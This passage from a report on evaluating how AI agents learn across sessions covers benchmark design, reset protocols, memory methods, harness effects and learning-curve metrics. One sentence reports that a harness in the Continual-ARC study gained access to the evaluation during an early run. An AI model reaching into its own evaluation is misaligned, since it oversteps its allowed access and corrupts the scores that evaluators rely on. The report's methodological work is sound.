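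Finally, the designer can keep the tasks private. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes hidden test data as often expensive to maintain and increasingly fragile over time. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those in LoCoMo's answer key. For benchmarks that regulators rely on, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests publishing the procedures, the evaluators' credentials and the validity tests, but not necessarily the tasks in current use.

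### Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) combines new writing, random parameters and counterintuitive rules in 20 text games. In SynergyCorp, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and infers his tastes from what he rejects. In GemForge, the player must discover which ingredients combine into valuable gems. Each game gives the agent a description of the situation, a list of permitted actions and the result of each action it takes. The same actions always have the same results, and the agent can't see the game's code.

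An episode is one complete play of a game. Ten of the games stay the same in every episode, while the other ten reshuffle the characters, objects or layout each time but keep the underlying rule. A run lasts five episodes, or ten for the five hardest games. Every system does three runs of each game, with nothing carried over between runs.

Li and colleagues express each score as a percentage of a reference score, which is a proven maximum for 14 games and a partial result or an estimate for the other six. They report four measures:

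- Peak is the best score in a run, averaged over the three runs.
- Mean is the average score over all episodes.
- Improvement is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few, using two at each end of a five-episode run and three at each end of a ten-episode run.
- Slope is the rise per episode along the straight line that best fits the scores.

If an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60, its peak is 60, its mean is 44, its improvement is 60 − 25 = 35 and its slope is 11. The researchers call the improvement "learning gain", but it compares late episodes with early ones, without a control. In the overall averages, each of the five hardest games counts three times, so they make up half the total.

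| System | Peak | Mean | Improvement | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenCode harness* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 | +5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 | +2.47 |
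| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 | +3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 | +3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |
| *Developer's own harness* | | | | |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 | +5.66 |
| *Human players* | | | | |
| Best player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
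| Best three | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 | +5.54 |
| Best five | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 | +4.62 |
| All players | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |

Among the eleven models run in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and mean, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 2.2 points more than Opus 5.5. That gap is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about four points for both models. The harness made a larger difference, since the older Opus 5 in Claude Code beat every OpenCode system on all four measures.

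The results suggest that the games require learning. Li and colleagues also tested three models that kept no memory between episodes, and their improvement was +0.3 for Kimi K3, −5.1 for Opus 5 and −0.1 for GPT-5 Mini. But the same agents had mean scores of 30 to 37, so general skill and learning within a single episode accounted for about a third of the reference score. That share varies a lot between games. Without memory, Opus 5 averaged 12.5 in Grapevine but 70.4 in DreamGarden, one of the games that count three times, so even an invented game can leave little room for experience to improve the score.

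A high score also doesn't prove that the agent found the rules. In Dungeon, Claude Code with Opus 5 reached the maximum score in all three runs by finding a good route, which is all the game rewards. Its logs contained no evidence that it had worked out the full map.

The benchmark's novelty is also temporary. The paper describes the games' hidden rules in detail, and for one game gives the exact mix of species that produces the maximum score. Models trained after October 2026 may have the paper in their training data. New random versions of the games would make the published solutions useless, but a model trained on the paper could still use general strategies from it, such as stealing lunches.

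### Complete records or summarised lessons

Li and colleagues used the games to compare ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next. One method puts the complete record of earlier episodes into the context and drops the oldest only when space runs out. Reflexion adds a short list of lessons after each episode, and ReasoningBank similarly adds reusable pieces of reasoning. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that tracks the state of the game. Agent Workflow Memory extracts procedures only from successful episodes.

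| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3: peak | Mean | Improvement | Opus 5: peak | Mean | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
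| Nothing | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

Complete records came first or tied for first on all three measures with Kimi K3, but came third on all three with Opus 5. So raw histories can beat more elaborate methods, as the paper claims, but not with every model.

The suggested explanation is that summaries turn weak evidence into firm rules. In one GemForge run, the agent using EvoTest with Opus 5 combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. By the fifth episode, its instructions ruled out every combination at that level or above, including ones it hadn't tried, and it finished with 83 of a possible 791 points. Li and colleagues say this case doesn't establish why the methods differ overall. Their results for the same game also give good reason for caution, because with Kimi K3, EvoTest's average peak was 81.8, compared with 28.6 for complete records, though both varied widely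 between runs.

Complete records were also expensive, at an estimated $3.09 per episode with Opus 5, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion. They suit runs of five or ten episodes, but several hundred would overflow the context window. *S3Gym* compared interaction histories, summarised memory and further training, and found that improvement depended heavily on the task and often failed to transfer. A designer who wants to compare memory methods therefore needs several kinds of task and more than one model.

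### When the world changes but the rule doesn't

In a game that repeats unchanged, an agent can improve by replaying the moves that worked, without understanding why. The reshuffled games are meant to prevent this. To measure how much such replay matters, Li and colleagues ran those ten games in two versions of ten episodes each. The rules were the same in both versions, but the world stayed the same across episodes in one and changed in the other. The table shows the slopes, in points per episode.

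| System | Drop in slope | Same world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.67 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.15 | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.94 | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.73 | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.88 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (nine games) | −0.41 | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 0.52 | 4.30 | 3.77 |
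| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.19 | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved faster than any other model when the world stayed the same. When the world changed, Sonnet 5 ranked sixth of the seven models in OpenCode, while Qwen 3.8 Max went from last to first. A benchmark that only repeated its games would have ranked these models very differently. The smallest drops could be due to chance, because each slope comes from three runs per game.

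The logs show that in the tenth episode of SynergyCorp, Opus 5 used what it had learned about the objects on a boss's desk to choose effective actions immediately and got the maximum score of 137, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. In one run of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, even though the menu changed and the king sometimes rejected the dish.

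The slope would also be lower if the changing worlds became harder as the run went on, but the results for Opus 5 without memory between episodes count against this. That agent couldn't learn from one episode to the next, and its slope was no lower in the changing worlds (−0.41) than in the same world (−0.49).

### Comparing agents with people

Li and colleagues recruited college students to play the same games through the same interface, with 21 to 30 players per game. They report that the best humans peaked higher than any agent, at 84.3 compared with 81.8 for Claude Code with Opus 5. But they chose the best player of each game after seeing the scores, so "the best human" can be a different person in every game. Each agent's peak is an average over three runs, without this selection.

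Selection of this kind raises a score even when everyone is equally able. Suppose 25 equally able players have peak scores that vary by chance around 44, with a standard deviation of 20. The best of them would score about 83 on average. The real students surely differed in ability, but we can't tell from a score of 84.3 how much of the lead is due to skill. The average peak of all the students was 43.6, lower than ten of the eleven models in OpenCode.

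Choosing players by their peaks also distorts the evidence about how people learn. In PrimordialSoup, the selected player reached the maximum score in the first episode and had no room to improve. Li and colleagues found that after a drop in score, the top three humans beat all their earlier scores in the next episode 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents using Opus 5. They suggest that people explore more. But players with high peaks are more likely to have set new personal bests, so some of the difference may come from the selection.

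The average player isn't an ideal comparison either. The students received rewards for the highest scores, but some may have lost interest. In Model Auditor, where the player probes a machine to predict its outputs, one of the top two players ran 40 tests in the second episode and none in the last three. The students also couldn't use code, while Opus 5 wrote programs to solve that game. The figure for all players may therefore understate what a motivated person with ordinary tools would learn.

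*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks them to justify summarizing the human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. The games paper gives the number of players, and their average score in an appendix. A better design would choose the top players by their results in ten games and report their results in the other ten. This would show how well good players learn without letting luck in the first ten games inflate the reported scores.

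### Invented worlds and real work

The more a designer does to exclude recall, the less the tasks resemble a job. A new employee at the refund desk would soon guess that a large payment needs somebody's approval, because she knows how shops protect themselves from fraud. She uses that knowledge to decide which explanations to test first, which is part of what makes her a fast learner. If the rule were that large refunds go through only on a blue background, her knowledge would not help her, and a test built on such rules would underrate her.

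Invented material also tends to be simpler than the real thing. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports that documents written entirely by language models were logically simple and much alike, and training on them brought little improvement. It therefore starts from real documents, changes the names and numbers, renumbers the sections and shuffles the lists. The Amazon database in Continual Learning Bench is a similar compromise, because an agent can use what it knows about SQL and online shops but can't have memorised the altered columns.

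An evaluator with enough resources could run both a realistic sequence and an altered version of it. Suppose the memory-wiped control scores 60 on the realistic version and 35 on the altered one, while the system with its experience scores 80 and 70. If the two versions are otherwise equally hard, prior knowledge adds 25 points to the control's score. It also hides some of the system's ability to learn, because experience adds 20 points on the realistic version and 35 on the altered one. The score of 80 matters most to a company choosing an agent for this job, while the gain of 35 is more relevant to how the agent would do in an unfamiliar job.

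## Controlling what persists, what is reset and what is being tested

An evaluator can attribute a gain to experience only if the run and its control differ only in that experience. Suppose she empties the refund agent's notes before every job in the control, but the shop's software saves the last entry in the reference field and suggests it on the next job. The control agent then gets the manager's code without its notes, so the measured gain shrinks even though the notes are as useful as before. If her clean-up script deletes the manual that came with the harness along with the notes, the control does worse than it should and the measured gain grows.

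### The steps of a run

The evaluator will often want to know partway through a run what the system has learned so far. To find out, she can insert a probe, a test that isn't part of the task sequence. A run with probes has five steps:

1. Start clean, with an empty store, new accounts and a fresh copy of the environment.
2. Decide what survives each session, both for the system and for its control.
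3. Record the state at the end of every session, along with the versions of the model and the harness.
4. Copy the state before a probe.
5. Restore the copy afterwards, so that the next task starts as if the probe had never happened.

*From Interaction to Capability* (2026) describes a simple case in which an agent operates smartphone apps. The agent starts each sequence of 50 tasks with an empty memory. Between tasks, the researchers reset the environment and the record of recent actions but keep the library of operations the agent has learned. They also keep the evaluator's annotations out of the memory, where the agent could use them as an answer key.

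*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses a fuller protocol with ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In its stream of 200 puzzles, 25 rules each appear eight times, always with a new grid and after gaps of up to 141 puzzles. For each puzzle, the solver can request up to eight worked examples and submit up to eight wrong answers. Each example or wrong answer adds one penalty point, and an unsolved puzzle gets the full 16. A system that remembers the rule can answer at once with no penalty.

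A clean start requires more than an empty store. The puzzles' rules and the programs that solve them have public names, so software with no AI model could look up the right program by name and finish the stream at no cost. To prevent this, the benchmark gives each rule a new random name in every run. The harnesses in the study also write and run their own code, and one gained access to the evaluation in an early run, so the researchers confine each harness.

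For the refund agent, a sensible rule about what survives might look like this:

| What remains after a session | System with experience | Memory-wiped control |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Clear | Clear |
| Notes, stored skills and searchable logs | Keep | Erase |
| Weights, if the system trains them | Keep | Return to the original |
| The harness's manual and standard instructions | Keep | Keep |
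| Payments, customer records and messages | Set to a prepared state | Set to the same prepared state |

The evaluator also has to decide when a session ends. Lenton and colleagues tell the system whether its final answer was right before it stores anything, since otherwise it might save a wrong guess as a lesson. Some systems keep working after the session. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called dreaming, in which Claude uses idle time to organise its memory and correct mistakes. The evaluator must then decide how much idle time to allow and whether to copy the system's state before or after it.

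Other things that change during a run also need a control. In one part of *AhaBench* (2026), an agent solves seven puzzles in a row, with hints that shrink at each puzzle from a full sample dialogue to nothing. Its scores could stay flat even if it learned a great deal, so the benchmark also gives it the same puzzle "cold", without the earlier ones.

### A probe is also experience

Suppose that after ten jobs, newer notes have pushed the rule about the manager's code out of the refund agent's reach. To measure retention, an evaluator tests the agent with a large refund after jobs 10, 20 and 30. On the first test, the agent needs six attempts to work out the rule again. It writes the rule down and passes the other two tests. The results show one lapse followed by a recovery, but without the tests the agent would have forgotten the rule for good. Hiding each test's result from the agent wouldn't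 fully solve this, because receiving the request is itself a hint that large refunds still matter.

Running each probe on a separate copy of the system prevents what it learns on one probe from affecting the next. Lenton and colleagues freeze the system at the end of its stream and give it 100 new puzzles based on the 25 rules that appeared in the stream, and 100 based on rules that didn't. Each puzzle starts from that frozen state, and the system isn't told that a test has begun. To reduce the effect of chance, it plays both tests four times, so testing takes 800 plays after a stream of only 200. The control plays another 800.

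A saved copy of the system has to include everything that affects its later behaviour: the notes, any search index built from them, the logs, the environment and the list of scheduled jobs. It may also need to include the date. If the harness gives old notes less weight and the evaluator restores a copy two days later, the notes will carry less weight than they should unless she sets the clock back.

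An evaluator can check that a reset works by giving the system a random eight-digit number in one session, erasing its state, and asking for the number in the next. A right answer almost certainly means that something survived the reset. A wrong answer is evidence that the reset worked only if the system can produce the number when its state is not erased, so the evaluator should test that first.

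### Systems that nobody outside can copy

Copying a folder of notes takes seconds, and some commercial memory services let users restore an earlier state. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store in which every change creates a permanent version, so a developer can see what the agent wrote and recover the memory as it was at a given time. An evaluator can also copy trained weights if she has the files. Lenton and colleagues saved every version of the small set of weights they trained, so they can rerun the model from any point in the stream.

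A company could instead offer a system that updates hidden weights as people use it, and let outsiders access it only by sending requests. The evaluator then has no files to copy and can't confirm that a reset button resets everything. Opening a new account gives her a clean start only if the company keeps each account's learning separate. If the company pools learning across accounts, the control's jobs and the experienced system's jobs train the same model. Both then improve, and the measured difference between them could be close to zero even if the system learns quickly.

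If the accounts are separate, she can repeat the jobs in new accounts instead of making copies. To probe a system after 25, 50, 75 and 100 jobs, she opens four accounts, runs a different number of jobs in each, probes each one once and never uses it again. This takes 25 + 50 + 75 + 100 = 250 jobs instead of 100. The four accounts will also have had somewhat different experiences, even on the jobs they share, because the agent doesn't act exactly the same way each time.

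If a company pools what its service learns from different accounts, only the company can supply a fixed copy of the service. Without one, an evaluator can report that the service improved over a month, but she can't tell how much of the improvement came from her tasks, from other customers or from an ordinary software update. She therefore shouldn't attribute the whole improvement to what the service learned from her tasks.

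### Memory and the state of the environment

The agent's work changes the environment, and these changes can help or hurt it later. An evaluator can separate their effect from that of memory by running four versions of a sequence. Suppose the refund agent completes 50% of jobs when she resets everything, 65% when she keeps only its notes, 60% when she keeps only the templates it has saved in the shop's software, and 70% when she keeps both. The notes add 15 percentage points when she resets the templates but only 10 when she keeps them, because some of the notes and templates serve the same purpose.

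Resetting the environment separately from memory assumes that the evaluator can tell the two apart. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing what agents remember, notes that coding agents' instruction files sit inside the code repository, and that the harness loads them into the context in full before the agent starts work. Restoring the repository would erase part of the agent's memory, but not restoring it would leave the control with lessons it shouldn't have. A reasonable solution is to count any instruction file that the harness loads as memory, wherever it is, and to store it separately between tasks.

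*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the environment's effect without any memory. It uses 198 states that coding agents left behind after submitting work as complete, although hidden tests still failed. The agent under test receives one of these states and the original request, with no record of what the earlier agent did and no warning that anything is wrong, so it has to find the mistakes in the code. A refund agent that takes over a batch with 22 of 40 payments made is in a similar position if its notes are gone.

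A reset can also destroy useful work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, reset the agent's coding environment once partway through each task, then compared its accuracy on the remaining steps with that of an unbroken run. The reset helped where the unbroken run had done badly and hurt where it had done well, which makes sense because a reset removes both errors and good work. But the paper sorted tasks by the unbroken run's accuracy on the same steps it used for the comparison. A task that scored 20% partly through bad luck would tend to improve on a second attempt even without a reset, and one that scored 90% partly through good luck would tend to fall. Sorting tasks by accuracy on the steps before the reset would reduce this problem.

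Some environments can't be returned to an earlier state at all. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents on mobile devices, where a complete reset takes several minutes. After each task, the device is only returned to its home screen, so changed files and clipboard text can affect the next task. The paper treats this as realistic training, with occasional full resets so that leftover changes don't make the tasks trivial. Even a full reset can't remove a social media post, because the post isn't on the device. Simulated accounts are usually better for a benchmark that needs a matching control.

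### Froger and others on sessions without resets

*No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), by Romain Froger and others, is probably the most direct attempt to measure what happens without resets. According to *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), it turns two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks. Conversation history, memory, files and the effects of earlier actions carry over from one task to the next.

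GAIA2 simulates everyday applications such as email, a calendar and shopping. A judge model compares the agent's actions and the final state of the applications with a reference, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). SWE-Bench Pro consists of coding tasks, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that a fix counts only if it passes the new tests without breaking anything that worked before. Both rules make sense when each task starts from a clean state. But if an agent's edits carry over, an early mistake might break a later test and cause a correct fix to fail.

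Voss reports that agents with good scores on the original benchmarks got noticeably worse as context, files and earlier errors built up. Froger and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents on whole sequences of tasks, so that an agent could learn how its earlier actions limit its later ones. This made the agents more reliable in continuous use, and the improvement transferred to other kinds of task without further training (zero-shot transfer). Voss gives no success rates for any of these results, so they are evidence of the effects' direction but not their size.

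Four things carry over at once, so the decline doesn't show that memory is harmful. An overfull context, an outdated note or a broken file could each have caused it. Keeping one of the four at a time and resetting the other three would help show which is responsible.

The improvement from training is also different from learning during the sequence. In a robotics experiment in *CRONOS* (2026), robots had to do four tasks in a row in the same scene. Those trained over long stretches without a reset did about as well on the first task as those trained in short episodes, but better on the later ones. On sequences they had practised, the longer training raised one model's success rate on the second task from 26% to 40%, and another's from 18% to 33%. They also did better on the later tasks in sequences they hadn't practised. These robots may simply have become better at working in a scene that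 earlier tasks had disturbed. Training on sequences could help Froger's agents in the same way, without improving their ability to learn from a new job.

### The harness is part of the result

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives the details:

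| Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer's models | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Adapter for OpenAI's models | 99.9% | $18,817 |

When the benchmark came out in March, every leading model scored below 1%. As Willison explains in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), the adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on work it has already done. The model was the same in both runs, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 37 points, so most of it must come from the harness. But the adapter changed two things at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The scores also don't measure learning from one session to the next, because reasoning preserved between requests can help within a single game.

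Harness effects appear in other settings too. Anthropic found that combining a memory tool with automatic clearing of old context improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 39%. Voss reports a 29% improvement from clearing alone, though the article's editor notes that this figure needs verification.

The best argument for a common harness is that it allows a fair comparison between models. If each developer uses its own, a high score could reflect a better model or months of engineering work on the harness. A common harness is also easier for outsiders to inspect and rerun. By contrast, an evaluator can't read the hidden reasoning state a model carries forward, even if she can save it and send it back.

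But a common harness can put some models at a disadvantage. If a model works best when it can reuse its earlier reasoning, a harness that discards that reasoning will understate what it can do. Lenton and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 31 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles in a plain loop that passed its answers to the benchmark, but only 18 in an agent harness called prime-agent. The harness abandoned many puzzles because it couldn't find a usable action in the model's replies. Customers also buy the model and harness together, so testing a model in its developer's best harness gives a better idea of what they will get.

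A developer's harness can also contain much of the solution. Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, in three harnesses, prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw. They measured each system's reduction in examples and wrong answers, compared with the control, when it met familiar rules again. As shipped, none of the three produced a measurable reduction. When the researchers asked the agent to save anything that might be useful, prime-agent achieved a 42% reduction, while the others' reductions of 18% and 7% were within the range of chance. When they told the agent to write, test, save and reuse a program for each rule, all three achieved reductions of between 62% and 72%.

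With those instructions, the agents were good at keeping lessons, but people had already decided what a lesson should look like. A customer with a new kind of work wouldn't have that help. A benchmark that accepts developers' own harnesses should therefore require them to finalize the software and its instructions before they see the tasks. The private puzzles that Lenton and colleagues use to verify outside entries serve a similar purpose.

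It makes sense to report results from both a common harness, to compare models, and each developer's own harness, to compare products. *SCLATE* (2026) goes further and runs five models in each of three harnesses on GAIA2. This can show whether one harness suits every model or only some. But it takes many runs, since 15 combinations with a control for each make 30 before any repeats.

Each system also needs a control that uses its own harness, and the evaluator should check that this control isn't unusually weak. A harness that handles an empty memory badly will have a low control score and a large gain, even if its users would do better with no harness. Lenton and colleagues therefore also run the models from outside entries without the harness, and flag any result where the control does worse than the bare model.

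### Finding where a lesson was lost

When a system fails to use a lesson, the cause may be a failure to write, store, retrieve or apply it. The evaluator can start by using the records to trace the lesson from the agent's notes to its context and then to its actions.

She can also intervene at each stage. Suppose the refund agent completes 40% of large refunds with its own notes, 45% when she adds a correct note to its store, and 90% when she puts the same note directly into its context. Writing a better note would gain only five percentage points, while making sure the agent saw it would gain another 45, so retrieval is the main problem. The 10% of large refunds that still fail could come from applying the lesson badly or from unrelated mistakes.

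Continual-ARC has examples of failures at every stage:

| Model and harness | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, hermes-agent | The agent saved general advice that made no difference to its spending | Writing |
| GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent | The harness kept only entries marked "global", and the agent never marked any | Storing |
| GPT-6 Luna, openclaw | The harness never moved a memory into long-term storage | Storing |
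| GLM-5.3 Flash, prime-agent | The right rule reached the agent on 40 of 154 returns | Retrieving |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prime-agent, with GLM's notes | It saved 34%, compared with 74% when GLM used its own notes | Applying, at least in part |

The retrieval failure shows how little an evaluator can learn from a full store. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every type of puzzle. But the harness showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before receiving the puzzle, so the right rule appeared only 26% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have seen a 25% saving, averaged over three runs, and might have blamed the model rather than the harness.

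With GLM's notes and no special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B showed no measurable savings. A small model may be unable to use a stronger model's notes, or the harness may have failed to show Qwen the right ones. The comparison in the table is more informative because both models had instructions to look up and reuse the saved program for each puzzle. GLM also wrote the notes in both cases, so the difference is more likely to come from how well each model used them.

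Swapping notes between models in this way is possible because the memory consists of ordinary files. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps all its knowledge in one directory of scripts and notes, which others can examine without access to the model that wrote them. The researchers used these files to study cases where outdated memory harmed the agent, and to repair that memory.

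Storage can also fail when several agents write at once. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a contract analysis in which agents updated a shared table simultaneously and kept only 41 of 57 required facts. When each contract had its own page that quoted the terms word for word, they kept all 57.

### Anthropic's study of agent memory

Anthropic studied similar questions with Claude and the video game Pokémon Red. It let two models keep a folder of notes as they played and compared them after about 10,000 steps. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives these figures:

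| Model | Files | Characters of notes | Badges won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | 413 | Nearly 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 10 | About 43,000 | 4 |

The counts vary slightly between accounts, and 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) gives nine instead of ten in its headline. Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object and character. Many of these notes soon went out of date, and the model once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out what was visible on the screen, such as its money total.

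Anthropic's Pokémon comparison is weak evidence that fewer notes are better. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that it covered only one game per model. Fable 5 is also a much newer model and might have won with any notes, or none. A better test would give each model the other's notes. If Fable 5 did badly with Sonnet 3.7's 413 files and Sonnet 3.7 improved with Fable 5's ten, the notes would explain more of the difference.

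Another of the Pokémon experiments comes closer to this. Claude had noted that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell from the same ledge three times and never reached the next town. The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected notes, it reached the town in just under 2,000 steps.

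The model and the starting notes were the same here, so the correction plausibly explains the success. But this is a single example, and the dreaming process could have changed other notes too. An evaluator could test the explanation by copying the original folder, correcting only the false sentence, and running both versions several times. Evaluators should also keep full logs, since Claude needed the log to discover that its note was wrong.

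Anthropic also used the database sequence from Continual Learning Bench. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that Sonnet 4.6 wrote down guesses about its mistakes without checking them, whereas Opus 5 saved rules it had tested. Telling the model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory. But Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Note-taking instructions can therefore help one model and hinder another, which is a further reason to report them with the score.

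How a system organises its notes affects what it can retrieve. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports an experiment on company mergers in which Claude answered questions that combined several sources. Claude scored 87% when it used a wiki it had built and 73% when it searched the documents directly. The experiment tests how well Claude can organise a library of documents, but not whether it learns from its own work.

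### When the lesson is in the weights

When a system stores a lesson in its weights, an evaluator has to infer the lesson from the system's behaviour because she can't read it directly. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B during the stream to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash's responses. The trained model saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones. When GLM taught Qwen through notes instead, Qwen showed no measurable saving on unfamiliar rules, even when both models had expert instructions.

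The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unfamiliar ARC puzzles, while the untrained model solved 18 in the same harness and 31 in the plain loop. About 13 of the roughly 32 extra puzzles could therefore come from learning to operate the harness properly, which has little to do with ARC. The other 19 or so suggest that the model also got better at the puzzles themselves, or at following the kind of expert advice that GLM had received. Giving the untrained model that advice directly raised its result to only 22 to 33.

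## Turning scores over time into measures of learning

A run produces one score per task, and plotting the scores in order gives a learning curve. The curve may rise because the system learned, but it can also rise because the later tasks were easier. Suppose two shops each try a refund agent for four weeks. Difficult Christmas returns become less common over the month at shop A and more common at shop B. The table shows the percentage of jobs each agent got right.

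| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, agent with its notes | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Shop A, memory-wiped control | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Shop B, agent with its notes | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shop B, memory-wiped control | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Shop A's agent has the steeper curve, but its notes did not help it. Shop B's agent hardly improved after the second week, yet by the fourth week it got three times as many jobs right as its control.

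### Slope

The simplest summary of a learning curve is the slope of its best-fitting straight line. If rₜ is the score at step t, and t̄ and r̄ are the averages of the steps and the scores, then

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(rₜ − r̄) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

The slope is (−1.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 + 1.5 × 70) ÷ 5 = 10 points per week for shop A and 3 for shop B, so it ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

Even when tasks are equally hard, a slow learner can have a steeper slope than a fast one. Suppose one agent scores 20 on its first job and 90 on each of the next nine, and another climbs evenly from 20 to 90 over the ten jobs. The fast learner has a slope of 3.8 and an average of 83, while the slow one has a slope of 7.8 and an average of 55. This is a good reason to report the average alongside the slope, as Learn2Play Bench does.

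A straight line also can't describe a memory that helps at first and later does harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes an experiment in which a language model kept condensing its written memory. The memory's usefulness rose and then fell until the agent did worse than it would have without memory. The damage depended on how much the model had rewritten, not on any single bad note. A line fitted to such a run could have a slope near zero because the rise and fall cancel out.

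Plotting the running total of the system's advantage over the control avoids this problem. The line rises while experience helps, stays level while it makes no difference, and falls while it hurts. Huang and Ma (2026) use such plots in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* for RIKA, a memory system they designed and tested on Continual Learning Bench. On the benchmark's medical sequence, RIKA's total began below zero and ended above it, so its notes hurt at first and later more than made up for it. The final total alone would not show the early harm.

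### Gain and normalised gain

The evaluator can calculate the gain separately for each task:

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(control)

She can add these up or average them over the run. The average gain is 0 for shop A's agent and 22.5 points for shop B's. Anything that makes a job hard for the agent makes it hard for the control too, so most of the effect of difficulty cancels out, but not all of it. On a job where the control scores 95%, the gain can't exceed five points, so an easy stretch late in a run will shrink the gain even if the agent has forgotten nothing.

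Normalised gain adjusts for this limited room:

normalised gain = (average with experience − control's average) ÷ (highest possible score − control's average)

Asawa and colleagues, who use it in Continual Learning Bench, trace the measure to education research, citing a 1998 survey of test results from six thousand physics students. Suppose experience raises one agent's score from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's from 0.8 to 0.9. Their normalised gains are the same:

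(0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50%

(0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 50%

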